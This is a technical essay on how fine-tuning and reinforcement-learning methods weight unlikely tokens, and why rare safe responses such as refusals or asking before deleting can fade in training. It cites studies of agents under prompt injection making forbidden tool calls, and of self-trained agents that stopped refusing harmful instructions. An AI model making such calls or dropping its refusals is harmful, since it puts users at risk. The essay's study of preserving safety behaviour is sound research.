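A refusal can have the opposite pattern, with one improbable token at the start and predictable text after it. For the 51-token refusal above, the method would give "Sorry" a weight of about 0.02 because the rest of the response is predictable. The method also gives less weight to predictable examples as a whole, so "Sorry" would keep about 0.3% of its weight under log loss, compared with 2% under DFT. A rule that identifies missing knowledge in biomedicine would therefore treat this refusal as noise.

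### Can a formula tell them apart?

Several methods from 2026 use the rest of the model's prediction as well as the target's probability. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), by Diao and colleagues, uses entropy as the weight, and TrimSFT uses the gap between the target and its strongest competitor. PriFT-mass, a variant of PriFT, adds up the starting probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the target and trains on the target only if they total at least 0.5. RankTuner, by Yu and colleagues, compares the target's rank with the rank expected from how spread out the prediction is.

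To see how they differ, suppose the target token has a probability of 5%. The model might give the other 95% to a single competitor, or it might spread it evenly over 19 others. The published formulas then give these weights, with log loss as 1:

| Method | One competitor at 95% | 19 competitors at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ProFit (threshold of 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
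| EAFT | 0.07 | 1 |
| TrimSFT | 0.0000002 | 0.17 |
| PriFT-mass | 0 | 1 |
| RankTuner | 1.26 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

EAFT and PriFT-mass restore the full signal when the model is uncertain, so they should help it learn unfamiliar facts. But they give little or no weight to a target when the model assigns high probability to something else, such as a harmful tool call. RankTuner gives such a target more weight than log loss does, because Yu and colleagues think confident mistakes most need correcting, but it would also give more weight to labelling errors.

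Experiments support parts of both approaches. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, EAFT nearly matched SFT in mathematics, at 69.3% to 69.4%, and lost only 1.0 point of general ability, compared with 4.6 for SFT. But when Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics score fell to 65.6%, and they concluded that some confident conflicts carry information the model needs. They also warn that EAFT is unsuitable for overriding a model's existing beliefs and can leave its confident errors in place. Teaching an agent to stop doing something it does almost every time requires such overriding. Yu and colleagues inserted noise into training examples and found that the most heavily weighted tenth of tokens contained 55% of the noise tokens when weights depended on entropy alone, 40% when they depended on probability alone and 26% with RankTuner. Their test doesn't show how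 to recognise a wrong but plausible label.

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies DFT's weight only to tokens below a probability threshold and leaves the others at full weight. This helps the model learn moderately unlikely tokens but does nothing for the least likely ones. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of whole examples that are unlikely under the model. Later in training, it replaces some of the most persistently unlikely examples with responses sampled from the model. In safety training, this could replace a refusal with the kind of compliant response it was meant to correct. Because the method ranks examples by average log loss per token, short refusals would be more likely to be down-weighted or replaced than long ones, in which easy tokens after the improbable opening lower the average.

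Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that reweighting tokens is too limited, because a non-negative weight can shrink a harmful update but not reverse it. Their method, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT with log loss, so unlikely targets get their full training signal. It then freezes the result and trains small gates that can weaken, reverse or amplify the learned changes for each token. The only training objective for the gates is to make the model's predictions less uncertain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCALE averaged 43.60% in mathematics, about 6 points more than DFT in the same experiments.

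Their analysis also shows when this can go wrong. In a simple model with one correct and one incorrect answer, reducing uncertainty helps only if the correct answer is already the more probable one. Suppose SFT raises an agent's probability of refusing from 1% to 30%, when refusing is correct. This is an improvement, but it makes the agent's prediction more uncertain, so training the gates to reduce uncertainty would tend to undo it. If SFT had raised the probability to 99.9%, the gates would tend to preserve the change. The information that refusing is correct has to come from outside the model, for instance from a developer who marks the safety examples and keeps them at full weight.

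## Do importance weights favour what the model already finds likely?

An importance weight can favour rare responses or common ones, depending on which distribution is in its numerator. Most training methods that use these weights divide the current model's probability of a response by an earlier version's. Their weights therefore favour responses that have recently become more likely, which may still be unlikely.

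### One formula, two directions

An importance weight divides a case's probability under a target distribution by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 logged runs in which users told an agent to free up disk space, and in 10 of them the agent asked before deleting anything. If the developer wants to train as if the agent had asked in 20% of runs, each of those 10 gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20. If the target is the current model, which asks in 0.1% of runs, each gets a weight of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

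| | Logged runs | Effective number if the target asks in 20% | Effective number if the target asks in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 10 | 200 | 1 |
| Deletes at once | 990 | 800 | 999 |

The first target up-weights rare examples, which is one possible remedy for neglect. The second gives more weight to examples to which the model already assigns high probability.

Engineers use the same formula to estimate how often a rare failure happens. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 ordinary runs will usually contain no failures. In the simplest version of rare-event simulation, they alter the conditions so that half the runs fail, then correct for the extra failures by giving each one a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs now contain about 500 failures, and the weighted average recovers the true rate of 0.0001.

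### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, treat a curated dataset as the successful part of a larger set of attempts. They show that ordinary SFT on the successes maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the source of the data. To tighten it, they multiply each example's log loss by

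q(y)/π_ref(y),

where π_ref is the distribution that produced the attempts and q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. As q approaches the current model, the weighted objective approaches expected reward.

Their example has two levers. The left one pays out half the time and the right one always does. Someone pulls them at random and keeps only the successful pulls, so the data contain twice as many right pulls as left ones. A model trained with SFT copies those proportions and earns an average reward of 5/6. With importance weights, right pulls gain weight as the model becomes more likely to choose them, until it pulls the right lever every time.

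The denominator can protect a rare response if it matches the probabilities of the source that generated the data. Suppose the source asked before deleting in 2% of runs, and a checker passed all of those runs but only half of the others. The filtered data then contain 2 asking runs for every 49 others, so SFT would train the model to ask about 4% of the time. With exact, uncapped importance weights, how often the source asked cancels out and only the pass rates matter. Training therefore moves the model towards always asking, although slowly at first if it seldom asks.

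Developers often can't compute the source's probabilities. Qin and Springenberg trained on reasoning written by a Gemini model whose weights they couldn't access, so they used their own model before fine-tuning as π_ref. The importance weight then measures how much an example's probability has changed since training began, so every example starts at a weight of 1, however unlikely it is. In the one-logit model, if the weight is updated with the current probability and kept between 0.2 and 1.8, raising a response from 0.01% to 50% takes about 5.8 units of time, compared with 10.2 under log loss and 10,017 under DFT.

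When examples conflict, the result of weighting them depends on the model's initial behaviour. In the earlier case, 2% of the examples are refusals that the model can't distinguish from the rest, and training with log loss makes it refuse 2% of the time. Adding weights with the same limits as before exaggerates the change from the starting rate, so a model that began by refusing 1% of the time would settle at about 3.6%, and one that began at 5% would settle at about 0.4%.

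Those figures are for a single token. Qin and Springenberg's main version multiplies the ratios across a whole response, so small changes compound. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% less likely, the product falls to 0.6%. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights, which also prevents very large weights from dominating training.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. With importance weights, it scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 56.7% after ordinary SFT, a difference of three questions out of 30. On GPQA it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6% after SFT. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with a weaker model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, which averaged 2.26% in mathematics with importance weights and 3.24% with SFT. Both comparisons measure capability, so they provide no direct evidence about rare safety behaviours.

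### How clipping limits unlikely tokens

Reinforcement learning uses a similar ratio. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from which GRPO borrows its update rule, computes for each token

r = π_new/π_old,

where π_old is the version of the model that generated the rollouts and π_new is the version in training. For each token, PPO and GRPO then maximise

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

A is the advantage, which in GRPO is the rollout's score relative to its group. The clip function replaces any r outside the limits with the nearer limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token in a good rollout stops contributing a gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and one in a bad rollout stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

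At the first training step on a new batch of rollouts, r is 1 for every token, so clipping matters only in later steps on that batch. *DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that takes 16 steps per batch.

This upper limit is much tighter for unlikely tokens. *DAPO* gives the example of a token at probability 0.01, which loses its gradient once its probability passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible. The limit never affects a token that starts above about 0.83. In *DAPO*'s training runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2.

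However, the limit moves with the model, because each new batch of rollouts resets π_old. If a token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round, the number of rounds it needs to get from 0.01 to 0.5 is

ln(50)/ln(1.2) ≈ 21.5,

or 22 whole rounds. *DAPO*'s remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28, which reduces this to 16. A token that starts ten times lower needs about 13 more rounds with the standard limit and 9 more with the higher one. Clipping is therefore a much milder brake than DFT's 1/p slowdown, with the same logarithmic scaling as log loss.

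The calculation is approximate, because updates from other tokens can push a token's probability past its clipping limit. It also assumes that the model samples the response in every round. With *DAPO*'s 16 rollouts per prompt, a response with 1% probability appears in about 15% of groups, and one with 0.01% probability appears in about 0.16%. For very unlikely responses, waiting for a sample therefore delays learning far more than clipping does.

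*DAPO* introduced the higher limit to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's samples for the same prompt become nearly identical. Its changes together raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME score from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher added 2 points when it was introduced after one other change. *DAPO* left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

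Later work suggests the higher limit helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that it slowed the loss of entropy in models that had already had alignment training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that it delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the limit of 0.2 changed the model's predictions at fewer positions than 0.28 did, but by more at those positions. *DCPO* (2025) goes further than *DAPO* by widening the relative limits as a token's probability falls, so an unlikely token's probability can change by roughly the same absolute amount as a likely one's.

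### Does the ratio reward the wrong tokens?

The ratio r affects the size of the update even when it stays within its limits. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, note that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The main difference between tokens is then the ratio, which acts as a weight on each token's log loss. In a successful response, tokens get more weight if they have become more likely since sampling and less if they have become less likely. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9, although it belongs to a response that training should reinforce.

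They describe this as giving too much weight to tokens that are already likely, but r measures how much a token's probability has changed. A token that rises from 0.010 to 0.011 gets a weight of 1.1, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.85 gets 0.94. A token at 0.9 can't get more than 1.11, because its probability can't exceed 1. The weights favour tokens whose probability is rising, so they favour likely tokens only if those tokens gain more consistently from one round to the next.

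To measure the effect, they trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of GRPO and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Treatment of the ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 61.6% |
| All ratios set to 1 | 63.5% |
| Successful responses: every token gets the response's mean ratio | 64.0% |
| ASPO | 65.0% |

The proposed remedy, ASPO, inverts the ratio for tokens in successful responses, so that tokens that have become less likely get more weight. It keeps the ordinary clip and also caps very large weights, because gradients spiked during training without this cap. ASPO beat GRPO on larger models too, by 65.7% to 63.3% on Qwen3-8B and 71.8% to 68.8% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. In coding, the 4B model scored 41.6% with ASPO and 38.7% with GRPO.

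Removing the ratio gives more than half of ASPO's gain in mathematics on Qwen3-4B, so the case against the standard weighting is stronger than the case for reversing it. The average ratio over a response was only about 1.0004. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that such small differences add up over many tokens and updates, and entropy did fall more slowly when they removed the ratio. But ASPO would do little for a refusal that the model almost never samples. When the refusal does appear, its tokens start at a weight of 1, as under GRPO.

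*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact importance weight for a token is the product of the ratios up to and including that token, because the new model may also be more or less likely to reach that point in the response. GRPO omits the earlier ratios, which biases the update but makes it less noisy. The first token has no earlier ratios, so the omission doesn't affect the weight on "Sorry" when a refusal depends on the opening word, but it can affect the weight on an agent's decision to stop after a long series of actions.

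Removing the ratio may hurt training when the rollouts are old. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* that weighting each token by its ratio worked better than using no weights. Their method replaces PPO's clip with a penalty for moving away from a recent frozen copy of the model. It beat GRPO in all seven comparisons that reused rollouts or trained on older ones, by up to 2.58 percentage points, and did about as well on fresh rollouts. In theory, the best update under this penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor before rescaling, so the probability of a rare correct response would grow by the same proportion as that of a common one.

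### When unlikely tokens dominate

Some researchers think unlikely tokens have too much influence on reinforcement learning updates. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, for a given advantage and importance ratio, the size of a sampled token's gradient lies between two multiples of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.01 therefore tends to produce a gradient about ten times as large as one with probability 0.9.

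They tested the consequences while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Updating the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training on those likely tokens directly did. In an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens in successful responses became more probable, although training should have raised the probability of them all.

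Training can still neglect a particular unlikely response. A token with probability 0.01 produces a large gradient when the model samples it, but that happens only once in a hundred attempts. Its average push, before accounting for the reward, is therefore p(1 − p), as small as under the a = 1 loss. Unlikely tokens can still dominate as a group, because at many points in a response the model spreads its probability over many possible words. A batch can therefore contain many large gradients from unlikely tokens but none from the token that begins a refusal.

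Advantage Reweighting, one of two remedies that Yang and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability. At α = 0.3, their setting for the puzzles, a token with probability 0.01 keeps 70% of its usual signal and one with probability 0.9 keeps 97%. DFT's weighting would correspond to α = 1. They recommend α between 0.2 and 0.3 for the puzzles and warn that values outside this range may do worse than plain GRPO. For mathematics, the best value was 0.1. Their results therefore support a slight preference for likely tokens, which would slow the learning of an unlikely response by a factor of at most 1.43.

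The other remedy, Lopti, updates the model first on tokens with a probability of up to 0.5, then on the rest, without reducing any token's weight. The second pass can then repair damage to the likely tokens. With the order reversed, training did worse than GRPO and eventually collapsed. On the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's performance over GRPO by 35.9% in relative terms, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains in mathematics were only about one percentage point. Since Lopti did as well as reweighting, much of the problem seems to be interference between updates, which developers can reduce without giving unlikely tokens less weight.

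Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite weighting in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Giving the least likely fifth of tokens in successful responses five times their usual advantage raised the model's entropy, while doing the same for the most likely fifth made entropy fall faster. Their final method boosts the unlikely tokens early in training, then gradually removes the boost, because keeping it for too long could make performance collapse.

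## What do rejection sampling and self-training leave out?

Rejection sampling can make an unlikely response reliable in a single round if the model produces it and the filter accepts only that response. But in practice, developers draw only a few samples per prompt, and many filters check only whether the model completed the task. Rare safe responses can then drop out of the training data or stay as rare as before.

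### One round

In each round, a developer samples K responses per prompt, filters them and fine-tunes the model on the ones that pass. K is usually small. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a typical range of 10 to 30. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a system for agents in the physical world, reports four samples per prompt and about a million examples after filtering.

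Suppose a share α of the model's responses to a prompt x pass the filter. As *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) sets out, a response y that passes then has the probability

π(y | x)/α

among accepted responses. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the new model would reproduce this distribution. It is the old distribution without the rejected responses, and everything that remains grows by the same factor, so accepted responses keep their relative odds. If a model refuses a harmful request 2% of the time and the filter accepts only refusals, α is 0.02 and the refusal rate rises to 100%.

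Rejection sampling changes the mix of prompts in the training data, giving more weight to those the model already handles well. The developer samples K responses to each prompt and accepts each one with probability α. If the developer keeps one accepted response per prompt, a prompt enters the training data with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. If the developer keeps every accepted response, the prompt contributes Kα examples on average.

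Take 100,000 prompts, of which 100 belong to a rare context where the model should refuse but does so only 2% of the time. With K = 4, each of these prompts yields at least one refusal with probability

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

About 8 of the 100 prompts therefore contribute an example. If the model answers ordinary prompts correctly 80% of the time, 99.8% of them contribute one. The rare context's share falls from one in 1,000 prompts to about one in 13,000 examples, or one in 40,000 if the developer keeps every accepted response.

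Drawing more samples helps a lot at a refusal rate of 2%, but much less when refusals are rarer. The table shows how many of the 100 prompts should yield, on average, at least one refusal.

| Refusal rate before training | K = 4 | K = 30 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 45 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

At a refusal rate of 0.1% and K = 4, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 samples is a refusal, which would leave no examples of the rare context in the data.

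Eight examples may still be enough to teach the model to refuse in this context, because the filter has removed every compliant response there. If they raise the refusal rate from 2% to 10%, the next round will collect refusals for about 34 prompts. But the model also trains on nearly 100,000 ordinary examples, most of which show it complying. If these lower the refusal rate to 1%, the next round will collect refusals for only about 4 prompts. Self-training can therefore make a rare response more common or even rarer, depending on how far a few examples generalise.

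Sampling settings can matter as much as K. The sampling program divides every logit by a number called the temperature, so values above 1 make unlikely tokens more common and values below 1 make them rarer. If "Sorry" has a probability of 2% at a temperature of 1 and "Sure" has the rest, "Sorry" appears 4.8% of the time at 1.3 and 0.4% at 0.7. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier series, found temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 best for one version of its chat model when drawing 10 to 100 samples. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) sampled at 0.7 in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*.

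Top-p sampling can remove the refusal altogether. It draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 0.95 for mathematics. With that threshold and a temperature of 1, "Sure", at 98%, would be the only token in the set, so "Sorry" could never appear, however large K was.

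### What the filter rewards

A filter that scores only task success changes the balance between safe and unsafe behaviour only if the two succeed at different rates:

new odds of safe behaviour = old odds × (success rate of safe runs / success rate of unsafe runs).

Suppose an agent is told to free up disk space, and it checks with the user in 2% of runs. The filter tests only whether the disk has more space at the end. If runs with and without a check pass equally often, the agent will still check with the user about 2% of the time after training. If runs with a check pass 50% of the time, perhaps because the simulated user doesn't always reply, and the others pass 90% of the time, the agent will check in 1.1% of runs after one round of training and 0.1% after five.

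Safe runs can also be more successful, so filtering for success can reduce unsafe behaviour. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as an agent under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a tool returns. A program checked every tool call against a written policy. Before training, 37.2% of test runs contained a forbidden call. Fine-tuning on the agent's successful runs reduced this to 30.8%, even though those runs were not filtered for compliance with the policy. Adding that filter reduced it only slightly further, to 28.8%.

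The second filter had little left to remove. Of 570 successful training runs, the checker flagged 71 for breaking a rule, and in 26 of those the user had actually requested the flagged action. Most violations were in the failed runs, which both filters discard.

Yu then trained on the discarded violations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes one more likely relative to the other. Violations fell to 10.3% of test runs when the rejected response in each pair contained a forbidden call, but stayed at 31.9% when it was a failure without one. So the agent improved mainly when it trained against the specific mistake. However, part of the gain came from the agent avoiding the payment tool, whose permitted uses fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs.

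Rejection sampling has no such way to correct a specific failure. Under log loss, a training example pushes down the logit of every token other than its target, with a strength equal to that token's probability. If an agent might issue a destructive command with a probability of 0.0001, a safe example at that point pushes down the command's logit with a strength of only 0.0001. If the failure occurs in one of 400 runs, the filter drops that run, and the training data look almost as if it had never happened. DPO could learn from that run, but a failure this rare has only a 4% chance of occurring in 400 runs.

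Rejection sampling discards failed runs whole, including the steps the agent got right. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which calls rejection sampling a standard way to train agents, examined 20 failed runs and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. If an agent checks a backup before deleting a file and then fails for an unrelated reason, rejection sampling discards the check too. The paper's method trains on the valid steps of failed runs.

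Developers can instead widen the definition of success. *EvoCUA* (2026), a paper on computer-use agents, includes impossible tasks. For these, the training data keep the agent's reasoning and its final decision to stop and report failure. An agent trained this way at least sees examples in which stopping is correct.

Filters that keep only one response per prompt can suppress a behaviour more severely. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 developers sampled K responses and kept the one that scored highest with a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. This doesn't preserve the relative odds of different behaviours. Suppose safe and unsafe responses are equally likely and the reward model scores every unsafe one slightly higher. A safe response is then kept only if all K samples are safe. When K is 10, that happens for about one prompt in a thousand, so a small scoring error could take a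 safe behaviour from 50% to 0.1% in one round. If the reward model ranks refusals first, the same procedure makes them more common. At K = 30, a refusal with a probability of 2% is kept for 45% of prompts.

Selecting for agreement between samples can have a similar effect when there is no answer key. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours prompts whose accepted samples reach the same answer, because agreement suggests that the reasoning is reliable and not a lucky guess. If a filter required three of four samples to agree, a refusal with a 2% probability per sample would pass for only about 3 prompts in 100,000.

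Removing the filter isn't a remedy either. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of the model's own agent runs. The average score was 0.421 after training on filtered runs and 0.205 after training on unfiltered ones, which was lower than before fine-tuning.

### Problems the model rarely solves

The best evidence that rejection sampling drops prompts comes from mathematics. In 2024, Tong and colleagues examined MetaMathQA, a dataset built by sampling solutions from GPT-3.5 and keeping those with the right answer. MetaMathQA had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. These problems were the largest difficulty group in that training set but accounted for only 10.5% of the generated solutions.

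Their method, DART, keeps sampling until each problem has enough correct solutions. One version collects 40 for every problem, and another collects more for harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. At about the same dataset size, 590,000 examples, Llama3-8B averaged 39.7% over six benchmarks with the version that favours hard problems, compared with 35.2% with ordinary rejection sampling. Its score on MATH rose from 39.7% to 46.6%, but its score on GSM8K, an easier set, fell from 81.7% to 81.1%. Two models that were already stronger at mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B, gained only about one point on average.

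Including a single solution wasn't enough for hard problems. When Tong and colleagues made sure that ordinary rejection sampling kept at least one solution for each problem, scores on MATH barely changed. For easy problems, a single solution could raise GSM8K scores by about 8 points when the dataset was small. It isn't clear whether learning to refuse is more like learning to solve an easy problem or a hard one. A model might need only one example if it already refuses similar requests elsewhere, but many if it doesn't recognise the danger.

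Sampling until enough solutions appear takes a lot of computing. DART needed about 150 million samples in total, which took 160 days on one A100 chip. Its generator was a specialised mathematics model that could solve nearly every problem in a test subset given enough attempts. If a model refused a prompt with a probability of 0.01%, collecting 40 refusals would take an average of 400,000 samples for that prompt.

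Ding and colleagues studied what happens when models train repeatedly on their own solutions. Compared with the original human-written data, the self-generated data contained fewer hard problems, shorter solutions and fewer sequences to which a language model assigned low probability. The last difference would partly be expected even without selection, because language models tend to assign higher probability to text from other models than to human writing, so the shift towards easy problems is better evidence of selection.

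Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With one or two samples per problem, three of the four models did worse than they did after ordinary SFT on the original solutions. Supplying a correct worked solution for every problem a model failed to solve improved results at every sample size, though these solutions also brought in information from outside the model.

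Their main method, Guided Self-Improvement, gives the model help with problems it solves less than half the time. These are the results for Llama3-8B, averaged over three benchmarks whose training problems it had used:

| Method | Training problems solved | Total samples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original solutions | – | – | 37.27% |
| Self-training, 8 samples per problem | 68.6% | 0.24 million | 36.87% |
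| Up to 128 samples for hard problems | 88.7% | 1.26 million | 37.55% |
| Full worked solution as a hint | 99.8% | 0.29 million | 39.14% |
| First steps of a worked solution | 90.2% | 0.32 million | 41.64% |

The model did best when it received the first steps and had to finish the solution itself. When it saw the full solution, it solved almost every problem but tended to skip steps. *Beyond Human Data* reports a related problem. When a model was shown the final answer, many more of its solutions reached that answer through faulty reasoning.

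Starting a response for the model could work especially well for refusals. In the running example, nearly all the difficulty is in getting the model to produce the first word, "Sorry", so a developer who supplies that word would get a usable refusal from almost every sample. The fine-tuning loss would have to include "Sorry" as a target, because a loss on only the remaining words would not train the model to produce it. Developers can also concentrate safety training on the prompts that a model most often gets wrong.

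Two studies show the same limit in more recent models. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined problems that the model had rarely or never solved before training. Self-training reached 0 to 2 of them in each run, while learning from an external teacher reached 8 to 11. On the problems that the model had never solved, no self-trained version gave more than one correct answer in 128 attempts. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trained agents for scientific discovery on their own successful runs. Across twelve families of tasks, the 9B model succeeded 14.8% of the time with this training and 9.0% without it. The five families in which the model had no successes before this training gained at most one, because they had supplied no successful runs to learn from.

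An alternative to a larger sampling budget is to make a model's samples differ in strategy instead of drawing them independently, as *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) does. The resulting data trained models better than independent samples did, even when independent sampling had a larger budget and found more correct answers. Such a method would help with a rare safe response if refusing or asking first were among the strategies the model considered.

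### Repeating the cycle

A response can disappear over several rounds of training even if the filter is neutral. Suppose the filter accepts both the safe and the unsafe response in the rare context, and the developer keeps one response for each of 100 prompts from that context. If the model gives the safe response 2% of the time, the data will contain two safe examples on average, but there is a 13% chance that they will contain none. If each new model copied the shares in its data exactly, the safe response would have a nearly 50% chance of disappearing within four rounds. Its average share across many runs would stay at 2%, because increases in a few runs would offset its permanent loss in many others.

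Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of deterioration model collapse. In their simplest model, each generation copies a finite sample from the one before. A response with probability below 1/M appears less than once, on average, in a sample of size M, so the least likely responses tend to vanish first. Eventually only one response remains. Each response's chance of being that one equals its initial probability, so the safe response above has a 98% chance of eventually vanishing.

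They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. Performance got worse, and the generated text became concentrated on sequences to which the original model gave high probability, though it also included some that the original model would practically never produce. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. These experiments did not filter for quality, and they generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours likely text more strongly than ordinary sampling does.

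*Llama 2* reports a milder loss in practice. The third version of its chat model trained only on selected samples from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming lines even though it improved overall. Later versions also trained on the best samples from all earlier versions, which reportedly fixed the problem, though the paper gives no figures for the loss or the recovery. *No Model Required* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that supports this remedy by showing that keeping all earlier real and synthetic data puts a finite limit on the error.

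Repeated training doesn't necessarily strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (May 2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and a belief that Nvidia's shares would fall. They sampled responses from each model, used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, and repeated the cycle. Another model scored how strongly each trait showed, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as having grown if its score was at least 15 points higher from the fourth cycle onwards than at the start.

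Traits rarely grew. When the models trained on free-form documents, a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs and persisted or faded in the rest. When they trained on chat responses, a difference of a few examples could change the result. A superstitious optimism grew when 24 examples had created it, but faded almost to nothing when 26 had. Larger samples mostly kept traits steady, in some cases for at least 20 cycles.

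Roe and colleagues also tried to reproduce cases from the chat experiments in which a trait had grown. When they started from the same model, with the trait already in place, 43 of 170 attempts succeeded, and in most of those the trait was hopelessness. When they also retrained that starting model, only 1 of 170 attempts succeeded. Strong growth in these experiments usually came with a loss of coherence, and some models wrote almost nothing but emojis by the end.

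The exception was DPO, where each cycle used the current model's responses as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the latest model, often while the responses stayed fairly coherent. Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly prevented that growth. Repeatedly training a model to prefer its latest outputs therefore seems to amplify traits more consistently than plain copying does.

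These results are evidence against the idea that self-training always makes common behaviours steadily more common. They are weaker evidence about rare safe responses, because the traits were broad styles and beliefs, which the researchers measured with questions chosen to bring them out. The training also didn't filter for task success, and such a filter could consistently favour one behaviour. For a safety behaviour that developers have only just taught, the concern is that it will fade.

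Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested safety more directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by comparing models before and after training on tasks the models had generated for themselves, mainly in coding and planning. Safety scores fell in every model. When they repeated one of the methods and tested the models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An agent trained to operate computers stopped explicitly refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

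The training tasks presumably gave the models few refusals to learn from, and these losses may be due more to that gap than to the use of self-generated text. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written examples can also erode refusals. Developers may be able to preserve refusals with self-generated data if they include harmful prompts and keep the model's refusals to them.

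## Does reinforcement learning pass over rare good responses?

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model samples, so rare good responses get few updates. Among responses that earn the same reward, the likelier ones tend to gain probability relative to the rest. In theorem proving, GRPO mostly failed to reinforce improbable correct proofs even when the model sampled them. When the reward doesn't depend on a behaviour, its rate can vary widely between runs of the same training.

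### How the likelier response pulls ahead

As in the earlier calculation for expected reward, policy gradient on average moves the logit of response i in proportion to

p_i × (r_i − r̄),

the probability of sampling the response times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward.

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a toy model with three responses, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. The two good responses, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, have the same advantage, A, so log(p₁/p₂) changes at the rate A(p₁ − p₂). A stays positive as long as the third response has some probability. The good response that starts out more likely therefore becomes increasingly likely relative to the other throughout training.

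The effect can be large. Suppose an agent completes a task without asking the user in 49% of runs, completes it after asking in 1%, and fails in the other 50%. Completing the task earns a reward of 1 whether or not the agent asks, and failing earns 0. By the time training with exact gradients has cut failures to 1%, the share of runs in which the agent asks has dropped from 1% to 0.2%. The logit for asking rises by only 0.02, while the logit for completing the task without asking rises by 2.3. Under rejection sampling with the same test of success, which ignores whether the agent asked, the agent would still ask in 2% of successful runs.

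Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so the outcome depends partly on chance. Geodesic simulated runs in which the two good responses started out equally likely. Exact gradients would keep them equally likely, but with sampled updates, the response that won out varied between runs, especially with small batches and a high learning rate. A response that happened to be sampled more often in the first few steps became more likely, so it was then sampled even more often.

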